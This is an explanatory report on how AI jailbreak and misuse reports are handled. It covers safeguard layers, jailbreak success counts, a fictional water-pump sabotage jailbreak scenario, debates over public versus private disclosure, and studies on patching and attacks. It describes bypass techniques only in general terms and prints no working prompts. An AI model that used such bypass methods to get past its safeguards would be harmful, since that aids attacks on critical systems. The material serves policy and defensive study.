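# Publishing AI Misuse Reports or Restricting Access to Frontier Models: Effects on Developers and Public Policy

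## What is an AI misuse report, and who can receive it?

An AI misuse report describes how someone bypassed an AI model's safeguards or used the model to cause harm. University researchers, hobbyists, journalists, rival companies and government laboratories may all write them. A report may go to a single engineer at the company that built the model, or it may be published online for anyone to read. Most of the debate about these reports concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer to the public as chatbots and to other businesses as a service. These developers want a model to help a programmer repair insecure code but refuse a thief looking for a way in, even though the two may type nearly the same words.

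A report can prompt separate decisions about information (how much to tell, to whom, and when) and access (who may keep using the model, and for what). One decision does not determine the other. A developer can withdraw a model without publishing the reason, and full instructions for defeating a safeguard can circulate on social media while the model stays open to everyone.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

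Developers use several safeguards against misuse because none is sufficient alone. Before release, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Monitoring examines records of past use and can detect misuse that only becomes apparent across many conversations. Account controls determine who gets access and let the developer ban users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this layering "defense in depth", a term from the security trade. The classifiers may still block a prompt that gets past the model's training, and if a user gets past both, monitoring may detect the misuse later and lead the developer to close the account.

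Classifiers have greatly reduced successful attacks, by the developers' own figures. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the company's version, and Anthropic later reported that attacks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against one with the first generation of classifiers. Classifiers also block harmless requests, partly by design. No clean border separates safe wording from dangerous wording, so Anthropic sets the classifier to trigger somewhat before the danger begins and calls the range in between the "safety margin". Requests in this range are probably innocent, but blocking them makes it harder for a disguised harmful request to get through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead.

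Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are designed to block all requests for ransomware or for the sabotage of power and water systems. They are also designed to block work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), until the company has better ways to limit it to known good actors. Lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly reachable servers, often go through, but a large fraction are blocked as a safety margin. The classifiers are meant to allow debugging but sometimes block it. Anthropic can adjust what its classifiers block after release. By August 2026, it had changed its biology classifier so that it triggered on many fewer benign requests.

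A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give output its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, sometimes one within the safety margin, which the developer blocked but never thought very dangerous. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. The line between the two is a matter of convention. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a test in which the non-profit FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, all built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

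### Three kinds of report

The most common kind of report describes a demonstrated bypass, in which someone tried to get past a safeguard and succeeded. Amazon researchers wrote one about Fable 5 in June 2026, and the US government's reaction took the model off the market for nearly three weeks. A demonstrated bypass proves that a safeguard can fail, but not that anyone has used the failure to do harm.

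A documented case of real misuse is evidence about the people involved as well as the model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Such evidence establishes intent and use, but it often doesn't establish uplift, meaning how much more the model enabled the user to do than existing tools and information allowed.

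A test of dangerous capability is a borderline case under the definition, because it involves no attacker and may involve no bypass. Testers measure what a model could do for a malicious user if nothing stood in the way. In spring 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, 285 hacking challenges and placed it about eight months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and alter it. A person who runs a private copy has no developer's classifier to get past, so an official may learn more about such a model from a capability test than from any jailbreak.

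Other bodies use similar categories under different names. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" for any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, "incident" for an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, exchange information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and "capabilities of concern", according to its *Progress Update*.

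### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

People who design reporting rules for AI borrow from software security, which has had a routine for reporting flaws for decades. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, describes an ordinary case. Hacktron AI, a security start-up, exploited a vulnerability in the software behind OpenAI's community forum to reach an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. It reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for such faults and usually pays them. OpenAI reviewed its systems and fixed the vulnerabilities. The fault was in an identifiable piece of software and could be repaired.

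A jailbreak may have no complete fix. A programmer can fix a bug by changing the faulty code, but a safeguard has no equivalent lines to correct. The model and its classifiers respond to a prompt based on how its wording resembles their training data, so a developer who blocks one wording may leave similar ones open. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. It adds that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, though those in other software are generally easier to find and patch. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found every system it tested still vulnerable to some form of bypass. A year later, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that the safety firm Gray Swan still found that safeguards against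 chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Partial fixes are still worth having, but how good they can get is disputed. Google has argued that these problems need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Results from FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, support this view. The search that broke Grok 4.5 for about $58 found nothing on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak, found elsewhere, that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. When a search of known techniques finds nothing, that is good evidence about cheap attacks but rather weak evidence about what determined attackers could do.

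The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reported that researchers in Italy got past the controls of 31 AI systems with one style of prompting, and explained that the leading companies all build their guardrails with the same basic techniques. When many software products contain the same faulty component, its maintainer can write one fix for all of them. AI developers share methods rather than a component, so each has to hear about the problem and then work out its own fix. *Policy Pulse* calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

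Software security has a common system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. For jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum had only a draft late in 2026 and was advising people not to rely on it yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak took place. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and said he had "liberated" it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Severity is hard to judge partly because it depends on circumstances a finder cannot see. When AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered bounty programmes for bypasses in 2025, their open questions included how to judge severity without knowing where and how a model is in use, according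 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### The routes open to a finder

The developer is the obvious first recipient of a report about a closed model, because only the developer can repair it. It can reproduce the finding, check its logs for others who have used the same technique, and change the safeguards. It can also ignore the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence of detailed chemical-weapon guidance, and by his account received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% provided no disclosure channel, while 18% explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI.

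A government can compel a developer to do what it will not do voluntarily, but more often it works as a tester and adviser. AISI passes what it learns to ministers and helps developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. This can produce quick results. After CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, so it is a poor guide to how fast a developer can deal with a pure jailbreak.

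A public post reaches every developer at once, along with users, officials and attackers. The finder can publish the working technique or only the fact that one exists, and including the technique makes the post much more dangerous. A journalist can check a claim, ask the company for comment and bring it to legislators who would not read a technical thread, but cannot fix the problem.

A clearinghouse is a third party that receives reports, grades them, alerts every affected developer and coordinates publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has served as one for software since 1988. A full clearinghouse for jailbreaks was still a proposal in August 2026, though parts of it existed. FLARE-AI, a tool built by Longpre and colleagues, lets a finder send one form to several developers and coordinators. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange also covers jailbreaks,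 but it is a private arrangement among companies. The US government has set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities under an executive order of June 2026.

Some people who find a way to misuse a model tell nobody. They may fear a ban or a lawsuit, since probing for harmful output breaks most developers' terms of use, or they may want to keep a working technique for themselves. Others might sell it. If they stay silent, people who would copy the technique don't learn it from them, but the gap stays open to anyone who finds it independently.

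### What a developer or a state can do in response

The mildest response is a patch, which for a jailbreak usually means training the model further or giving the classifier new examples. A developer can also tighten the classifier more broadly, but this blocks more legitimate work. Banning accounts removes known offenders but doesn't block the technique, which another user can try from a new account.

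Other responses limit who can use the model. In a staged release, the developer releases a model to successive groups and monitors what happens. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* described OpenAI doing this with its GPT-5.6 models in summer 2026. With restricted access, only approved users get the model or some of its capabilities. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public while giving Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Withdrawal removes access for everyone.

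A state can ask a developer for changes, test them, set conditions for release, or restrict who may have the technology, but it has no classifier of its own to adjust. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 through an export control directive, which requires permission before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone.

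### One finding, two routes

Suppose that an engineer at a water company, who tests chatbots in her spare time, finds a way to make a model from a developer called Alder give detailed answers about sabotaging pump controls. (The engineer, the companies and the finding are fictional.) The technique works on eight of the ten harmful questions she tries, and it also works on a model from a competitor, Birch. Eight in ten would pass FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak if ten questions about pumps counted as a domain, but Alder could reasonably reply that they do not.

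She writes privately to Alder. Its staff reproduce the result, call it narrow, and two weeks later ship a classifier that stops the technique nearly every time she retries it. The model also starts refusing ordinary maintenance questions from waterworks technicians, and nobody tells them why. No regulator knows about any of this. Neither Alder nor the engineer has told Birch, so the technique still works there.

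Now suppose that she posts everything on a Friday evening, including the working text. Alder and Birch learn of it within the same hour as anyone who wants to attack a waterworks. Both companies add crude, broad blocks over the weekend. Other researchers repeat the test, find that a third company's model also fails, and argue about whether the answers contain anything that isn't in the manufacturers' manuals. By Wednesday, a reporter has called, and an official has asked Alder whether the model should stay on sale.

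Whoever the engineer sends the report to, Alder still has to decide whether to let everyone keep asking its model about pump controls, or only utilities whose identity it has checked. That decision depends on what an attacker could do with the model and what utilities would lose if access were restricted, which are the same whoever receives the report.

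## Why publish a misuse report, and why keep it private?

Few people on either side think the water engineer should keep her finding from Alder. They disagree about whether anyone else should learn of it and, if so, how much and how soon. Many of their arguments come from software security, where researchers and companies quarrelled over the same questions before settling on a compromise.

### From CERT/CC to the fixed embargo

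Under that compromise, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC has worked this way since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how the centre accepts reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies, arranges embargoes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. No company can suppress a finding indefinitely because no single company owns it.

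An embargo with a fixed end gives the company time to repair the fault and gives the finder leverage, because the flaw will become public even if the company does nothing. Embargoes vary in length. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional period as a few months. Jeremy Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, gave 90 days as the maximum for the open-source projects whose reports he coordinates. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready and will hold it back for at most seven days after that, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. On linux-distros, a mailing list for coordinating fixes across versions of Linux, the count starts when the report arrives.

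*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a 2019 debate in which AI researchers borrowed this vocabulary. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on software security. A University of Washington team released the code for Grover, a model built to write fake news, reasoning that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 with a fellow student, objected that software embargoes often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several.

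These arguments were about whether to release a model, a bigger step than describing how someone misused one. But Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies to both. Rules for software bugs work because of particular facts about software, and those facts may not hold for AI.

### The case for publication

Advocates of publication argue that a developer has little incentive to fix a flaw nobody outside the company knows about. The flaw does little damage to the company's reputation, while a fix takes staff time and may make the product worse for honest users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the company may be legally safer if it never acknowledges the report, since legal scholars have warned that a documented risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Even Gleave's own organisation, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that these developers dispute severity,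 set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act.

The usual reply is that threatening to publish can have the same effect as publishing. A finder who reports privately and sets a publication date gives the company a reason to hurry without helping attackers in the meantime. This works only if the finder is free to publish. Bounty programmes for jailbreaks often require finders to sign away that right, which leaves them unable to make the threat.

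Advocates of publication also say that users and legislators need this information. A legislator who never hears about failed safeguards cannot judge whether voluntary safeguards are enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want policymakers to learn that jailbreaks exist, and users and the wider public to learn it when that is safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) otherwise offers arguments for caution, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders.

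Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a warning helps only people who can act on it. Software users can install an update, but people who learn that criminals can fake a familiar voice on the phone have no similar fix, and may begin to distrust genuine calls. With jailbreaks, the people at risk are often not the model's users. A water company's customers, for example, gain little from knowing which chatbot will discuss pump controls. The case for publishing is stronger when the readers are legislators, who can change the rules. They could get a confidential briefing instead, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether they had ignored it.

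The argument from shared flaws is harder to answer. If one technique works on several companies' models, a report to one company leaves the others exposed, as Birch was. A co-author of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) wrote in a post for Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, that AI systems have complex supply chains and "transferable flaws" that can affect many parties. The paper, by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a coordination centre that would send each report to everyone affected and manage the date of publication. Shared flaws are therefore a reason to tell more than one developer, but not necessarily to tell the public. Publication still has the advantage of reaching companies that nobody thought to notify.

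Finally, claims of safety need outside checks. Developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives developers a motive to understate what testers find. A company's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is weak evidence if the people who might have found one cannot say so.

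Defenders of private reporting can answer that checking a claim requires only a competent outsider. A government laboratory could reproduce a jailbreak and publish only its verdict. If everyone is invited to test a model, someone must also sort and manage the reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI warned, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, that this could take considerable effort and that a disclosure programme does not by itself make a model safer. Both points are fair, but a tester who needs the developer's permission to publish a verdict provides little check on the developer. At a minimum, then, outsiders must be free to report their conclusions, even if they keep the prompts to themselves.

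### The case for private reporting

Attackers read what researchers publish, which creates what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the forms he distinguishes fit jailbreaks well. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the working text of the engineer's prompt. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, because a capable person can fill in the details. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public, because attackers have many ways to do harm and must search for a good one. A post announcing that a model will explain how to sabotage pumps could shorten that search even if every fact in the model's answers appears in a manual.

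How much attackers gain from publication depends on their abilities. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the most capable would have discovered the knowledge themselves and that the least capable cannot use it. Publication therefore helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" between them, where people can apply a finding but could not have discovered it. Ready-made attack code extends this zone to people with very little expertise. A working jailbreak does the same, since anyone can paste it into a chatbot. Acting on the chatbot's answer may still be hard if it contains instructions for a chemical weapon, which require materials and laboratory skill. Using working malicious code takes much less.

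One reply is that determined attackers already have the technique, or that someone else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing a technique does less harm if attackers are likely to find it independently. But they want researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable, and to disregard the excuse that a colleague will publish anyway. If every researcher relied on that excuse, nothing would be withheld. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

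Bostrom acknowledges that secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is an argument against conspicuous suppression, such as a legal threat over something already posted, but it hardly applies to a finder who quietly emails a developer.

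#### When there is no complete fix

The case for publishing software flaws depends heavily on how easy they are to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that automatic updates deliver it. They contrast this with door locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system. Publishing the flaw was normal by the standards of his own field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

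Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be more like the locks, because it exploits social habits that are hard to change. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They considered only security, and said the wider benefits of open science might still justify publishing.

Their factors give a mixed result for jailbreaks. The developer of a closed model can protect every conversation at once by changing its classifier centrally, which is better than most software companies can do. But the repair is usually partial, because the weakness comes from the way the model works. Open-weight models are the worst case because nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded, so a published technique may work on those copies for as long as they exist.

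Advocates of publication reasonably argue that a partial fix to a closed model can still be quick and useful, and that someone who finds a problem and waits for a complete fix may wait forever.

#### The unilateralist's curse

Private reporting also works only if everyone who finds the problem keeps it private. Suppose several researchers find the same jailbreak, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All of them mean well, but each has to estimate the consequences, and some will be too optimistic about publishing. If even one of them publishes, the others' silence achieves nothing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) sets out this problem with a simple model.

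Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative here, and let each of N researchers estimate it with a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that any one researcher wrongly thinks publication worthwhile is p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If publishing has a true value of −1, and researchers' estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone researcher publishes about 16% of the time. With four researchers deciding independently, at least one publishes about half the time, and with twenty, about 97% of the time. The most optimistic researcher decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

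Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. The finder can apply it by assuming that she is the most enthusiastic of all the people who could publish, and lowering her estimate of the benefit accordingly. In a version of the model where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only if she estimates the benefit above 0.54, and each of four only above 1. A more practical way is to let a group or an institution decide. A researcher can comply with a decision not to publish while still believing that publication is right. Discussion might also resolve the disagreement, but when the information is dangerous, people may disagree about whether to share the evidence at all.

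Critics doubt that more conformity would be an improvement. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the later version of the paper, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which concedes that the principle might not have had a net positive effect historically, since dissidents whom institutions tried to suppress often began what people now recognise as progress. The essay argues that society already discourages lone action in many ways and doesn't need to discourage it further. Where extra caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, its author thinks that people already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Advocates of inaction should therefore argue from specific harms rather than from a general rule of deference.

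A commenter on the essay points out that its model assumes everyone is judging the common good, yet many of the officials who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. A developer that favours silence about its own product has a similar conflict of interest, so its reluctance is weak evidence that publication would do harm. Researchers also have a conflict, since publication can build their reputations.

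Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, because a single pessimist can block an action that needs everyone's agreement. If five developers must all consent before an advisory goes out, it can't go out until the most reluctant one agrees.

#### Alarm and bad policy

A frightening report may push officials into a poor decision. A screenshot of a chatbot explaining sabotage doesn't show whether the explanation is correct, how often the technique works or whether the same material is in a library. Bostrom accepts that partial information can be dangerous, but observes that the best response may be to provide more information.

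Keeping a report private does little to prevent overreaction either. The report that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 was private. When officials act on a confidential report, independent researchers cannot repeat the test or tell the officials they have misread the report.

### Do AI tools make embargoes pointless?

An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile finds the same flaw. In spring 2026, open-source maintainers began to doubt that this condition still held, and argued about it on oss-security, a public mailing list. Stanley opened the discussion on 28 April by describing a deluge of reports from researchers who used large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, to search for flaws. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything an LLM had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that LLM services train on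 what users type and might reveal one user's secrets in answers to another.

Other maintainers had seen signs that different people were finding the same flaws. Clemens Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) saw duplicate reports arrive in the few days it takes to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, concluded that "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He had started to release fixes promptly and remove unneeded details from the accompanying notes.

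A day after opening the discussion, Stanley set out the considerations on each side. His coordinators were struggling to handle so many reports in private, and embargoes were ending early by accident. Developers were using public LLM services to write fixes for flaws that were supposed to be secret. A public report would let the wider community help. But colleagues told him that some business contracts forbid LLM operators to learn from customers' data, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, much longer than his 90-day limit. They also said that LLM searches are slow and expensive, so "anyone could find it" is true only in the sense that anyone with enough time and money could find any flaw. Stanley settled on avoiding embargoes unless they were necessary.

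The sharpest dissent came from an account called ROI AI (2026), which posted from a sales address. It had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, and nobody had told it that any were duplicates. It said it would not have reported one serious flaw had it known that the project would make it public. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), who thought maintainers should treat LLM-found flaws as already public, replied that many maintainers no longer answer invalid reports, so silence proved little. He also suspected that the account was a marketing bot. Even if it was, finders who expect immediate publication may stop reporting.

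Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, wanted a firm rule that security bugs found with standard AI tools be treated as public. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true", because a skilled person might guide a tool to a bug others would miss. But he had seen as many as three reports of one issue within two days. Under the Linux kernel documentation, people who find a bug with AI assistance should now treat it as public, but should not post a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, which maintainers can request privately.

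The maintainers were describing their own inboxes, and none of them gave systematic counts in the discussion. Duplicate reports also come from people who chose to report, so they don't directly show that attackers are finding the same bugs, though that is a sensible inference.

The argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. An embargo on one of the easy Grok 4.5 jailbreaks that FAR.AI built from publicly documented techniques would probably protect very little. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that took weeks of skilled work would be closer to Tarreau's exception, and an embargo on it might well work. Publishing a jailbreak also brings less help with the fix than publishing a Linux kernel bug, which volunteers can repair because the code is open. Only Alder's staff can change Alder's classifier. For closed models, easy rediscovery is a stronger reason for developers to fix a jailbreak quickly than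 for finders to publish the technique.

### What to publish, who decides, and when

People who disagree about embargoes often agree on publishing that a flaw exists and withholding the means of exploiting it. ROI AI accepted that maintainers could reasonably work on a change in public if they left out sensitive details, and the kernel developers who rejected secrecy still keep reproducers off public lists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more openness about jailbreaks, think it unsafe to post a powerful one on social media. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

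That line is harder to draw for a jailbreak than for a bug. A kernel developer can describe a fault without supplying the program that triggers it. A jailbreak may be little more than an idea, such as the style of prompting that got researchers in Italy past 31 systems, and naming the style helps a reader begin to reproduce it. But if the report is too vague, nobody outside the company can check it, and publication loses much of its value as a test of safety claims.

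The sides still differ over who should decide. The developer knows most about how far a repair has progressed and has the most to lose from publicity. The finder doesn't have that conflict of interest but may know little about who else is using the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the task to a clearinghouse, which would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. This fits Bostrom and colleagues' advice to defer to institutions, provided that the developers who fund the clearinghouse don't control it.

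The other disagreement is about timing. Under one Linux custom, the embargo begins only when a fix is ready, which would let an AI developer keep a jailbreak secret for as long as it calls the repair unfinished. Under the other, the embargo begins when the report arrives, so the public would learn of the flaw on a predictable date, perhaps while the technique still works.

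## Does publication speed up fixes, and does it help attackers?

The dispute over timing depends on how much sooner a company fixes a flaw once the public knows about it, and how many more attacks happen in the meantime. Economists began measuring both for software in the early 2000s. Their results suggest that publication leads to earlier fixes and earlier attacks, although the sizes of these effects are much less certain than the headline figures imply. For AI companies, the closest thing to a measurement compares firms that researchers criticised by name with firms they did not, and it covers face analysis rather than chatbots. The evidence on jailbreaks consists mostly of single cases.

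### How fast software companies patch

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, of Carnegie Mellon University, worked on studies of both questions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) studied how quickly vendors (the companies or projects that make the software) released patches and whether disclosure made a difference. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, a mailing list where finders could post flaws in full detail. They found that disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in 2010.

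The 137% can be read as an increase in the daily chance of a patch. If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret, publication would raise that to about 2.4% and shorten the average wait from 100 days to 42. Real vendors don't have a constant daily chance, so this example only gives a sense of scale.

Open-source projects patched faster than companies with closed code, and both patched severe flaws sooner than less severe ones. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors, and that vendors valued its analysis. If so, part of the apparent effect of publicity may come from having a competent intermediary, and reporting privately through one could achieve some of the same speed.

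The main difficulty with any such study is that finders choose which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the researchers' data, which cover 2001 to 2003. In a simple plot, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, contrary to the popular belief that disclosure speeds up fixes. The post sensibly suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors work on those first.

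To allow for this, the blog fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how severity, type of vendor and other factors change the chance of a patch on any given day. It concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer, or 63% longer in a later version of the model. But this reading appears to be backwards. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means that the event, here the patch, comes sooner, and the blog's averaged coefficient for private reporting is positive. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are also positive, and the original study found that vendors patched both faster. Read in the usual way, the blog's model gives privately reported flaws a 35% higher daily chance of a patch on average, but a lower chance for flaws from 2003.

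The model fits poorly, as acknowledged in the blog, so it does not refute the original finding. The peer-reviewed estimate is still the better evidence that publication speeds up patching, but it depends heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for the kinds of flaw that people publish. It also describes vendors of more than twenty years ago.

### How attackers respond

Attacks are harder to count than patches, because many victims never notice an attack and others don't report one. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, avoided this problem by using honeypots, computers put online purely to attract attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its hostile traffic is much easier to identify. The researchers used recordings from 14 honeypots, made over nine periods of five to seven days between November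 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for the traffic patterns that attacks on each flaw produce. Using recordings let them identify attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

They began with a simple economic model, which is useful because it separates the ways in which publication can raise or lower the number of attacks. In slightly tidied form, the total number of attacks is

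A = N · m · κ · F(κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c])

Here N is the number of potential attackers and m is the share who know about the flaw. Each attacker can launch up to κ attacks at a cost of c per attack, and a successful attack is worth ρ. A share n of computers have the flaw, and owners have patched a share θ of those. F(x) is the share of attackers who can write or obtain attack code for less than x.

Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it and makes attack code cheaper over time, but warned users may take precautions. A patch protects the people who install it, though attackers can study it to work out what it repairs. Arora and colleagues concluded that theory could not settle which effects would outweigh the others.

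The honeypot data also leave some doubt about whether publication helps attackers. On average, the honeypots recorded 0.55 attacks per day on each secret flaw, 0.45 on each public flaw without a patch, and 0.07 on each patched flaw. These averages mix very different flaws, so the researchers compared changes from one period to the next, using flaws that stayed secret as a control group. On this measure, publication added 0.74 attacks per host per day, and patching an already public flaw removed 0.48.

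Both figures look too large, because the table behind them seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the table lists the change as a rise of 1.96, and the averages include that error. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publication to about 0.25, which is smaller than the study's standard error of 0.33, and reduces the benefit of patching to almost nothing.

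The researchers put more trust in a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time, in which publication added about 0.11 attacks per host per day and releasing a patch added another 0.17. When they also allowed for the time since each event, they found a burst of attacks at publication that gradually declined, and a large drop when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public. But the sizes this version predicts are hard to believe. It predicts about 35 attacks per host per day for a flaw that has been public for a year without a patch, while the honeypots recorded an average of 0.45 for published, unpatched flaws.

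The instability isn't surprising, since attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws. In most versions of the analysis, publication increases attacks, but none provides a reliable estimate of the increase. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted attempts rather than damage, and that honeypots attract crude attacks but miss those aimed at a particular organisation.

The honeypots also showed that secret flaws were not safe. Attackers tried 28% of them, on average about eight months before publication, compared with 22% of the flaws that were public and unpatched, though some of the matches may have been attacks on similar, older flaws. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time, which suggests that attackers were learning from the patch.

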